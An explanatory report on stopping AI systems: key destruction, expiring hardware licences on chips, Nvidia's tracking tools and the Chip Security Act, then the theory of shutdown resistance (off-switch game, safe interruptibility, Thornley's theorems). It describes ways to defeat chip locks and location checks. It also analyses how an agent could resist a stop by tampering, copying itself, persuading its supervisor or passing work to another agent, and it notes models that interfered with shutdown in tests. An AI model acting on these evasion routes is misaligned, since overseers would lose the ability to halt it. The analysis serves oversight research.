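### Destroying the key as an off-switch

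If a company destroys the only key to its weights, every encrypted copy becomes useless, including stolen copies that it can't find. No developer can disable published weights this way.

Suppose the invoice company deletes the key at noon. A thief's encrypted copy is now useless. But a server that loaded the model at nine o'clock has the weights in readable form, so it keeps paying invoices until someone shuts it down. After a restart, it can't load the model. If an engineer kept a readable copy on a laptop for testing, anyone with the laptop can still run the model.

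Destroying the key therefore works as an off-switch only if no readable copy of the weights exists, inside a running enclave or anywhere else, no backup of the key survives, and no one kept the data key after an earlier release. A company can't easily prove all this. It can reduce the risk of a surviving readable copy by destroying the originals once it has encrypted them, or by training the model inside an enclave so that the weights never leave in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe both options. Either has to be in place before anyone wants to use the switch.

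Destroying the key is also drastic, because it leaves both the thief and the developer without a usable model. That gives the developer a strong incentive to keep a backup, which defeats the purpose. Destroying the key could be illegal in some cases, since the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights. Taking the key service offline prevents new loads just as well and is reversible. The developer could also divide the key among several custodians so that none could restore the model alone.

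Neither measure affects a model that is already running. To stop one, the enclave program could erase the weights unless the key service renews its permission every few hours. The company could use attestation to confirm that the server is running this version of the program, but the program would also need a clock that the server's owner can't set back. Some proposals would build a similar check into the chip itself, as a licence that expires.

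### What encryption never covers

Encryption controls who can read the weights, but most harm from AI systems doesn't require reading them. A fraudster with a stolen login to the invoice agent can use the model as fully as the supervisor can. So can an employee who asks it for help with something the company would never allow. In both cases the key service has released the key to the right enclave, which is running the approved program.

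Encryption also doesn't prevent harmful output from a model running as permitted. An attestation report can confirm that the expected software is running, but not whether the model will give good answers or obey an instruction hidden in a bill.

Confidential computing can also hide users' prompts and the model's replies from the cloud provider. This is valuable to a hospital or a law firm, but it can make misuse harder to notice, because the provider can't see a user asking for help with an attack. A developer that wants both privacy and monitoring has to run the monitor inside the enclave, with code that everyone can inspect in advance, and decide what it may report to people outside.

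## Can a chip be made to refuse unlicensed use?

An enclave program that erases the weights unless a key service renews its permission can limit one company's copy of one model, but not a model that anyone can download. Every copy of a model has to run on some chip, though, and a large model needs expensive chips that few companies make. If those chips stopped working without regular permission, the limit would cover whatever ran on them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes in detail how to build such a chip, but so far the design exists only on paper.

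### How the chip counts down

The scheme relies on digital signatures. An authoriser, perhaps a national regulator or a group of governments, keeps a private key, and the chip contains the matching public key.

1. The manufacturer wires the public key into the chip's circuits, where no software update can replace it.
2. When the chip needs permission, it generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser.
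3. If the authoriser agrees, it signs a licence that is valid for that nonce and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount of work to a counter, the usage allowance.
5. Each operation takes one off the counter. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops calculating.

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and each licence permits another 10²¹. One licence then lasts 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, which is about 11.5 days, or 23 days at half speed. The owner can't reuse an old licence because it won't match the new nonce, which contains 128 random bits. Even after trillions of licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is below one in 10²⁵.

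The chip fails closed, meaning it stops unless new authorisation arrives. Petrie chose this design, known as a deadman's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The counter also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

If the network fails or the authoriser's office burns down, lawful users can't renew their licences, and their chips eventually stop too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. But a long licence also delays a stop. If an authoriser learns that somebody is misusing a freshly licensed chip, it can refuse the next licence, but the chip will still run for eleven and a half days. Cutting the allowance to 10²⁰ shortens the wait to about 28 hours, but then a 28-hour outage stops everyone. Neither setting would have interrupted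 the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### An amount of work, not a purpose

The counter falls by one for each operation, whether that operation helps to pay an invoice or design a weapon. A licence therefore limits how much an owner can compute, and the authoriser has to find out by other means what the computation is for.

The amount requested can still be informative. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use up 100,000 of the licences in the example, and an authoriser that received so many requests from one company could ask questions before signing. The company could lie or spread the requests out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND calculation that somebody could disguise the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²². As with the forty payments of £490, the remedy is a shared total, which requires the authoriser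 to know which owners are working together.

Small models are even harder to control through chips. Ansari cites research showing that models well below the usual thresholds can be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to catch them would disrupt a lot of academic and business work. Much of what people want to govern also happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists twenty ways to govern models while they run, eight of which have no direct counterpart in hardware.

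Petrie suggests that later versions could tie a licence to particular weights or an approved task. The chip would then need to recognise the task, which is much harder than counting.

### The designs and how ready they are

Petrie's chip has thousands of small "security blocks", each with its own nonce, counter and signature check. Each block does a simple job the chip can't do without. One might route data, sending a packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Without a licence, that block stops routing and the chip's results are wrong.

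Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 per block leaves little margin, because smartcards and payment terminals have needed extra circuitry to withstand the kinds of attack these blocks would face.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt training runs above a certain size worldwide. It compares several mechanisms, including licensing in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Firmware licensing could be added to existing chips through an update, and the paper cites an estimate that it would take less than a year to develop. Intel already offers something similar that lets buyers of its Xeon processors pay to switch on extra features remotely.

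Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of blocks each demand a licence | Requires R&D (Ansari) | Needs new chips |
| Licensing in firmware | The chip's existing software counts operations | Under a year (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | A skilled owner may alter the software |
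| Supervisor processor | A second processor in a sealed box watches everything the chip does and issues receipts for it | Several years (Al Ramiah and colleagues); requires R&D (Ansari) | One box to break into |
| Fixed sets | Chips communicate quickly only with a fixed group of other chips | Under a year for limits on cables and buildings (Al Ramiah and colleagues); speculative inside the chip (Ansari) | Training can now spread over slow connections |
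| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights during training, and an outside body controls the key | One to five years (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

The supervisor processor, which its designers call FlexHEG, comes closest to recording what a calculation was for. Each chip would attach a receipt to its partial results, and adding up the receipts would show how much computation had gone into a finished set of weights. Splitting a training run into pieces would then be harder to hide, provided every chip involved issued receipts.

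According to Ansari, RAND describes a licensing scheme in which a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its normal performance. This is easier on a lawful owner who renews late than a full shutdown would be. But 10,000 expired chips could still do the work of 100 licensed ones, so the scheme slows a large owner down without stopping it.

The mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable today are mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, export controls and inspections. For counters and limits inside the chip, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. If a leading chip firm had started in December 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

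### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Existing products can report on a chip or control the traffic around it, but they don't stop it when a licence runs out. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, is a program that data centre operators install on their own servers. Nvidia says it only reads data and can't change a machine's settings. Every day it collects signed evidence that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the program can report a chip's location but can't disable the chip.

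According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said before the release that the tool would estimate a chip's location from communication delays. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If it arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world would be enough for such checks, at a cost of under $1 million over several years.

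The location check finds the device that signs the reply, which may not be the chip. Researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel processors. Someone who did the same with another chip could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer challenges while the chip ran somewhere else.

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, so Jacobs thought it unlikely to prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not said when the rule would start, which generations of chip it would cover or what would happen to a company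 that refused.

The daily integrity check works only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A $160 million smuggling operation that US prosecutors shut down in 2025 dealt in H100 and H200 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. Both chips belong to the older Hopper generation, which the check does not cover.

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

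In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing from the company, but Nvidia's announcement in November makes his account more plausible.

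The Chip Security Act would also let the department rely on inspections without any technical check. The version that a House committee passed in March includes periodic audits at the customer's site in its definition of a "chip security mechanism", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert. Rehman objects that the inspections should be random, because an owner who expects an inspector can move the evidence. The department would have a year to impose the rule and could require only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law, which would exclude a licensing circuit that nobody has built.

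Nvidia's Sentry, announced in October 2026, enforces a different kind of limit by controlling agents' requests for access. It runs on BlueField-4, a processor separate from the GPU, in what NVIDIA (2026) calls an isolated hardware layer. Nvidia says it can block an agent's connections within milliseconds. Because Sentry doesn't depend on the server's operating system, it should keep working after an agent escapes its software sandbox, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains. That makes it a promising place for the invoice company's payment rules.

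However, the operator writes Sentry's rules, so a government cannot use Sentry to limit the operator's own conduct. Hardwareluxx also points out that Nvidia now supplies both the machines that run the agents and the machine that monitors them.

### An owner with a laboratory

Anyone who owns a chip can spend as long as they like attacking it, and attackers with cheap equipment have already defeated some confidential computing systems. Petrie's design avoids one weakness by storing only a public key on the chip, which leaves no secret worth extracting. An attacker would have to disable the locks instead, for example by disturbing the power supply at the instant a block on the chip checks a signature.

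The large number of blocks makes it difficult to disable them all. Suppose an attacker can disable any one block without damage 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 1,000 blocks on a chip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 blocks it is about one in 22,000. But identical blocks share design mistakes, so one flaw in the signature check would open all 10,000. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, some resistant to quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

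Ansari argues that the right test for a chip's lock depends on the attacker. For a company that wants to avoid fees or paperwork, breaking the lock only has to cost more than obeying the rule. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably unlock a few chips, but editing thousands one at a time would be impractical. For states, Ansari would settle for evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material.

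A state could do more damage at the factory by adding a back door to a whole production run. Petrie's safeguard is to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. Every chip sampled would contain the back door, so the hard part would be recognising it.

### Chips already sold, and chips made elsewhere

A law cannot add circuits to chips already in data centres. Their firmware can be updated, but owners who expect an update to restrict their chips have a reason not to install it.

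The problem of existing chips shrinks somewhat over time. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years, the total would be about 28 times as large, and today's chips would account for under 4% of it. But they would still work as well as they do now, so a group that needed only a modest number of chips could use old ones.

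The same argument assumes that the new chips have locks, which depends on who makes them. As of 2023 only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, made the most advanced logic chips, and a few governments could have imposed a design on nearly all such chips. China is investing heavily in its own production. Ansari writes that the opportunity created by this concentration may end at about the time the locks would be ready, and cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's industry. Locks could have the same effect if buyers resent them and switch to makers who leave them out.

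### Who holds the signing key

Whoever controls the private key can halt every chip that depends on it by not issuing new licences. A thief with the key could sign unlimited licences, and the authoriser could not replace the matching public key in chips already made, because it is part of the circuit. If every copy of the private key were lost, the chips would stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several countries, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all.

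Petrie also proposes splitting the power to sign licences. Ansari reports a plan that would require all, or a majority, of a set of governments to approve a licence. Requiring more approvals makes licences harder to forge but easier to block. Suppose five governments each hold a share of the signing power. If any three can sign, a thief needs three shares to forge a licence, and no single government can stop the chips. If all five must sign, a thief needs every share, but any one government can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative, with no prototype.

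Countries that import their chips may reject either version. The IAEA inspects reactors with the consent of their governments and can't switch them off from abroad, whereas a licensing authority could shut down a data centre remotely. In 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, rejected kill switches as well as back doors in the title of a blog post. PC Gamer quotes his view that a secret back door is always a dangerous vulnerability, whatever its purpose. Supporters could answer that a licensing circuit needn't be secret and that buyers could inspect the design. That would address the worry about hidden access, but importing countries could still object to who signs the licences.

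Attackers might also use the switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among its open questions how to stop human hackers or a misaligned AI system from shutting off other people's AI.

### When models need less computation

A limit on computation restrains capability only while capability requires a lot of computation. Ansari treats better algorithms as a threat to any rule based on computation, because each year developers can reach the same performance with less. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari cites an analysis that calls this threshold "structurally obsolete" because developers can now make open models that reason well with a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed.

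In the example, 10,000 chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, using ten licences each. If better algorithms cut the computation required tenfold, the same model would take 10,000 chips using one licence each, or 1,000 chips using ten each. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in its main training. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit.

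Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold will go out of date, and would have experts lower it whenever a new model matched earlier performance with less computation. This keeps the threshold current, but each reduction affects more ordinary users and does nothing about models already trained. The better reply is that efficiency gains also benefit whoever has the most chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, while algorithms were also improving. So licences may slow the most advanced developers for some time, even though they can't keep any particular ability out of reach for long.

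### Cutting off access instead

The invoice company's agent runs on chips owned by a cloud provider, which can already stop the agent by suspending the company's account. Ansari calls this kind of control widely used.

| | Provider cuts off access | Chip's licence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Backing | Physical custody of the servers, and the contract or court order behind it | A signing key, an honest manufacturer, and circuits that the owner can't alter |
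| Delay | Only the provider's own | Up to eleven and a half days in the example |
| What stops | One account | Everything running on the chip |
| Reach | The provider's own machines | Every chip with a lock, wherever it is |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Design |

A licence adds little where a provider is willing to act, partly because the provider can see more than a counter records, including who is paying, how much power the servers draw and how they communicate. Software that uses such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though Ansari warns that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

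A licence is useful when no such provider exists, as with chips that a smuggler runs in a private warehouse. Because the counter resets when the power goes off, a stolen chip with Petrie's locks would arrive unable to calculate. The smuggler could still send the chip's nonce to the authoriser through a shell company in a permitted country, and the authoriser would sign the licence without knowing where the chip was. To prevent that, the authoriser would have to check the chip's location before signing, and the licence would then be only as trustworthy as that check.

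## Would an AI system have a reason to interfere with its own stop?

A chip whose licence has expired stops calculating, whatever software is running on it. Most stops in use today depend more on the software. The invoice agent's stop button sends a message to a program, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine might end that program or start a copy of itself elsewhere before it is stopped. Whether it would try depends on the dispositions it acquired in training.

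Researchers often describe such systems as wanting or preferring things. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses these words for any system that acts as if it wanted something, as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate.

### The argument and its premises

The basic argument is that if a system pursues a goal, and a stop would prevent it from reaching that goal, then interfering with the stop serves the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume that the system has a survival instinct, and it seems to apply to almost any goal, so researchers call self-preservation an "instrumentally convergent" goal.

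The first premise is roughly true of today's agents. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give answers people prefer and to complete tasks. An agent built on the model can work towards a goal for hours, but the goal comes largely from its instructions and usually ends with the task.

The second premise depends on what counts as reaching the goal. If the goal is to get the company's bills paid, a clerk can still meet it after the supervisor stops the invoice agent, perhaps a day late. A stop prevents the agent from reaching its goal only if training has made it pursue something narrower, such as finishing its own run.

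The system must also be able to recognise a stop and interfere with it. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that can do neither because it has no information about its operators and no way to affect them. A coding agent is different because its model has learned from text that discusses off-switches, and the agent can often run commands.

Even then, the argument shows only that interference would serve one of the system's goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that a system may have several, including respect for what people ask of it. Disabling the button would help the invoice agent get bills paid but would defeat the aim of following the supervisor's instructions, so the argument also needs a premise about how the system weighs its goals. Thorstad's main target is the claim that an AI system would resist a stop even when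 continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. That claim needs still stronger premises, because a catastrophe would defeat most goals.

Krakovna and Kramar try to supply the missing premise in a 2023 result that Thorstad examines. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Suppose one of these functions favours shutting down in a new situation. Swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the system can keep returning to produces another function that fits the data equally well. This new function favours staying on, provided the system gives enough weight to later rewards. With ten such states, there are ten functions that favour staying on for every one that favours shutting down.

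Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even though no training example mentioned one. This seems right, but models generalise imperfectly, and some have interfered with a shutdown in tests. The premises leave interference possible but don't show that it is likely. How likely it is depends largely on what the system has learned about stop requests.

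### A game with an off-switch

One proposal is to build a system that treats a stop as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) models a machine that tries to benefit a person but is uncertain what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the machine off. Let *U* be the action's value to her, which she knows and the machine doesn't.

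| The machine's choice | She would allow the action | She would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, bypassing her | *U* | *U* |
| Waits | *U* | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the invoice agent has a batch of payments ready. Based on the agent's evidence, the batch is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, perhaps because a bill may be forged.

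- **Acting** is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Waiting for a person who never errs** is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she stops the bad batch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful. The machine waits because the person's decision gives it information about *U*, not because it has a built-in duty to obey.

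Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e* for either kind of batch. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*. This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

Of that 11, refusing good batches accounts for 9 and approving bad ones for 2. A supervisor who approves everything makes waiting worth 7, the same as acting, so the machine gains nothing by evading her, but she also provides no protection. An overcautious supervisor who refuses every bad batch but also more than 22% of good ones makes waiting worth less than 7, so in this game the machine has a reason to evade her.

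The reason to wait also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If *p* is its probability that the batch is good, acting is worth 30*p* − 20 and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 10*p*. The advantage of waiting is therefore 20(1 − *p*), which falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. If the person can err, waiting is better only if their error rate is below 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Probability that the batch is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an unerring person | Waiting wins if she errs less than |
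|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Few human reviewers err as rarely as the last two rows require. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the system is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. They don't regard this as a defect in every case. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But a machine can be confident and wrong. If a good forgery raises the invoice agent's estimate to 0.999, the agent has the least reason to preserve the supervisor's power to refuse when that power is most needed.

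Making the machine doubt everything doesn't solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. More serious objections concern the set-up itself. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine might not defer because it might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The person and the machine may also have different information, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If the agent has seen a delivery record that the supervisor hasn't, it may reasonably conclude that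 she refused the payment because she is missing that fact, not because the payment is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their game, where the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might do best to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game also leaves out any loss from waiting. In the example, if a delay cost the company more than 2, say through a lost discount, the machine would do better to act than to wait, even with a perfect supervisor.

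Language models aren't known to choose by calculating expected values like these. The game describes which behaviour would serve a person's interests, and training that rewarded good results for her might push a model toward that behaviour, but the game doesn't establish that any existing model will wait.

### Learning from interruptions

A system with no prior information about off-switches could still learn from experience to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, a trip outside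 is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it brought in the boxes from outside. A robot that could disable its off-switch might learn to do that instead.

The remedy is to keep interruptions out of what the robot learns about its task. Pressing the operator's button temporarily replaces the robot's way of choosing actions, and the robot keeps learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner "safely interruptible" if any bias from interruptions disappears over time.

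Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose a robot goes outside, where its best next move is worth 10, but the operator forces a halt worth 0. Q-learning, a standard method, values the trip by the best next move available, so it uses 10 and the halt doesn't affect its estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the move that actually followed, so it records 0 and learns that going outside is bad. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also show that even an idealised learner that finds the best behaviour in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system must resist being stopped.

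The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the robot can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action in every situation. A button that always worked could prevent that exploration, so the button must sometimes fail early on. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works with probability 1 − 1/√*n* after *n* visits to a situation. It would fail one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000, which is unacceptable to an operator who needs the stop to work from the first day.

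The result's main limit is that it covers only what a system learns from interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, accordingly classes it as one subproblem of corrigibility, the broader aim of building systems that let people correct them. A language model can pick up the idea of evading a stop from its training text before anyone interrupts it. Developers also commonly train such models by scoring the models' own attempts, which in this respect is more like Sarsa than Q-learning. If the invoice company retrained its agent on the agent's own runs and gave stopped runs a low score, it could teach the agent to avoid stops. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the stopped runs is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

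### Can a useful agent be neutral about its off-switch?

Thornley asks what preferences a system would need to leave a shutdown button alone. The "shutdown problem" is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions.

| Result | Conditions on the agent |
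|---|---|
| If it prefers that the button stay unpressed, it tries to prevent a press. If it prefers a press, it tries to cause one | Other available options don't affect how it ranks two options. Its rankings are transitive: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. It thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. Moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it, and neither does the act of tampering in itself |
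| If it distinguishes finely between outcomes, it will usually have a preference about the button | Other options don't affect its rankings, which are transitive and complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal |
| If it is patient, it will in some cases sacrifice something now to control the button later | The same three, and it is indifferent between two histories with the same success at every step and the same shutdown time. In some cases it accepts less now for more later |

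Suppose there is a 20% chance that the supervisor presses the stop button if the agent leaves it alone, and a 5% chance if the agent interferes with it. Suppose also that interfering has no downside for the agent. An agent that ranks continuing above stopping will then prefer to interfere, because doing so raises its chance of continuing from 80% to 95%.

An agent that ranked continuing and stopping equally would have no reason to interfere with its own stop, but Thornley shows that this is hard to combine with being useful. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run, because it prefers that long run to the one with two. The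 same reasoning applies to every short run, so each can tie with at most one long run. At most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are therefore ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent prefers one length to the other.

An AI system may interfere with its stop button even if it has to give up some progress toward its goal to do so. Thornley supposes that an agent would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, which requires little patience. The agent will then give up the 50 and spend this period blocking the button, if that lets it find 101 in the next.

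Designers can be sure that an agent won't tamper only if they are sure that it violates at least one condition. An obvious candidate is indifference to tampering, since developers could train an aversion to tampering by penalising it. Thornley doubts that this gives real assurance. An agent that learns not to block the button might still hide behaviour that would lead someone to press it, talk that person out of pressing it, build a decoy or make a copy of itself without a button. The aversion could also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it finds an unusually large opportunity.

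Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when its owner says to. The theorem about tampering concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A supervisor's request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. An agent that gives weight to her wishes will also care whether it obeys or ignores her, so it no longer meets the theorem's condition of indifference to tampering. Thorstad adds that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is still very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

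This is a good reply to the claim that having goals normally leads to interference, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the agent. If the agent treats a request to stop as evidence, the problem in the off-switch game returns, because a very confident machine gives that evidence little weight. The reply also applies less to tampering before any request, such as switching off the alert that would have prompted one.

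Another option is to drop completeness. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained small agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still preferring better results within each length. In simple grid games, the agents learned to choose between lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length they got. Thorstad objects that such agents collect less overall. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, such an agent collects about 50 on average, while an ordinary one would collect 100. This loss is serious for an agent that has to decide how long to work, but it matters less for the invoice agent, whose hours the company sets.

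### Why obedience can't be one more weighted goal

Suppose designers simply make obeying a stop worth a lot. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why any fixed amount can fail. They assume that the value of the task and the value of obeying are independent, in which case the system's total is a sum:

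total value = value of the task + *γ* if the system does what the person said about stopping

If obeying a stop is worth *γ* = 100 to an agent and paying an invoice is worth 8, it will stop when twelve invoices are left, because it would gain only 96 by continuing. With thirteen left, it would gain 104, so it will continue. For any finite *γ*, enough remaining tasks are worth more than obeying. Making *γ* infinite removes the problem but makes the system useless, because infinity plus 8 equals infinity plus 5, so the system can't tell a better task from a worse one.

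One proposed solution is to rank options as a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then, only if those match, by the second. The system first compares options by whether they obey the instruction about stopping, and considers the value of the task only when options tie on that point. No number of invoices can then outweigh a stop, but the agent can still choose between invoices. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no quantity of the lower-ranked value can add up to outweigh the higher-ranked one.

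The value of being off also has to depend on what the person said. Benavoli and colleagues warn that the data developers use to teach a system people's preferences may not record what the person said. If most examples favour staying on, and none records whether anyone had asked for a stop, the system learns to prefer staying on in every case.

*Human Control* (2023) gives another reason not to settle for a high rate of obedience. If a system has any chance of disobeying a stop, one can construct a situation in which it does worse than a system that is off. For example, if it disobeys once in 1,000 stops and each disobedience causes a loss of a million, the expected loss is 1,000 per stop.

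The simplest argument against absolute priority is that real tasks are limited. If the invoice agent never has more than 50 invoices in a run, it can gain at most 400 by disobeying, so a weight of 401 is enough. This works as long as the designer has foreseen every gain available to the system, but it fails in the case that worries Thornley, where the system finds an opportunity larger than any in training.

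*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that a system that gives one goal absolute priority over another prefers the tiniest gain in the first to a huge gain in the second. An agent that put obedience first might refuse to process invoices if the work made it a thousandth of a second slower to notice a stop. Benavoli and colleagues see the same problem in a rule like "do not kill", which might keep a robot from ever driving, since every trip carries some risk. They think a stop instruction is easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for its effects, as pilots prepare for the autopilot switching off.

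*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that a system with an absolute duty will be motivated to find loopholes in it, so designers have to state the duty precisely and train the system adequately to follow it. For example, an agent might hand its unpaid invoices to another agent and then stop on command. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build their ordering into a real system. Their result describes what a dependable disposition would look like, but nobody has yet shown how to confirm that a trained model has it.

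### A stop that needs the system's cooperation

If the agent's own program has to receive the stop command and act on it, the stop depends on the agent's disposition to cooperate, however reliably the agent has behaved so far. Perez, whose project reviewed about 130 sources, found real engineering progress on the problem of systems that resist being stopped, but no robust solution.

Controls outside the agent, such as payment software that refuses new instructions after a stop, work whether or not the agent would rather continue, as long as it can't change or bypass them. The supervisor can therefore rely on them without first settling the arguments about the agent's preferences.

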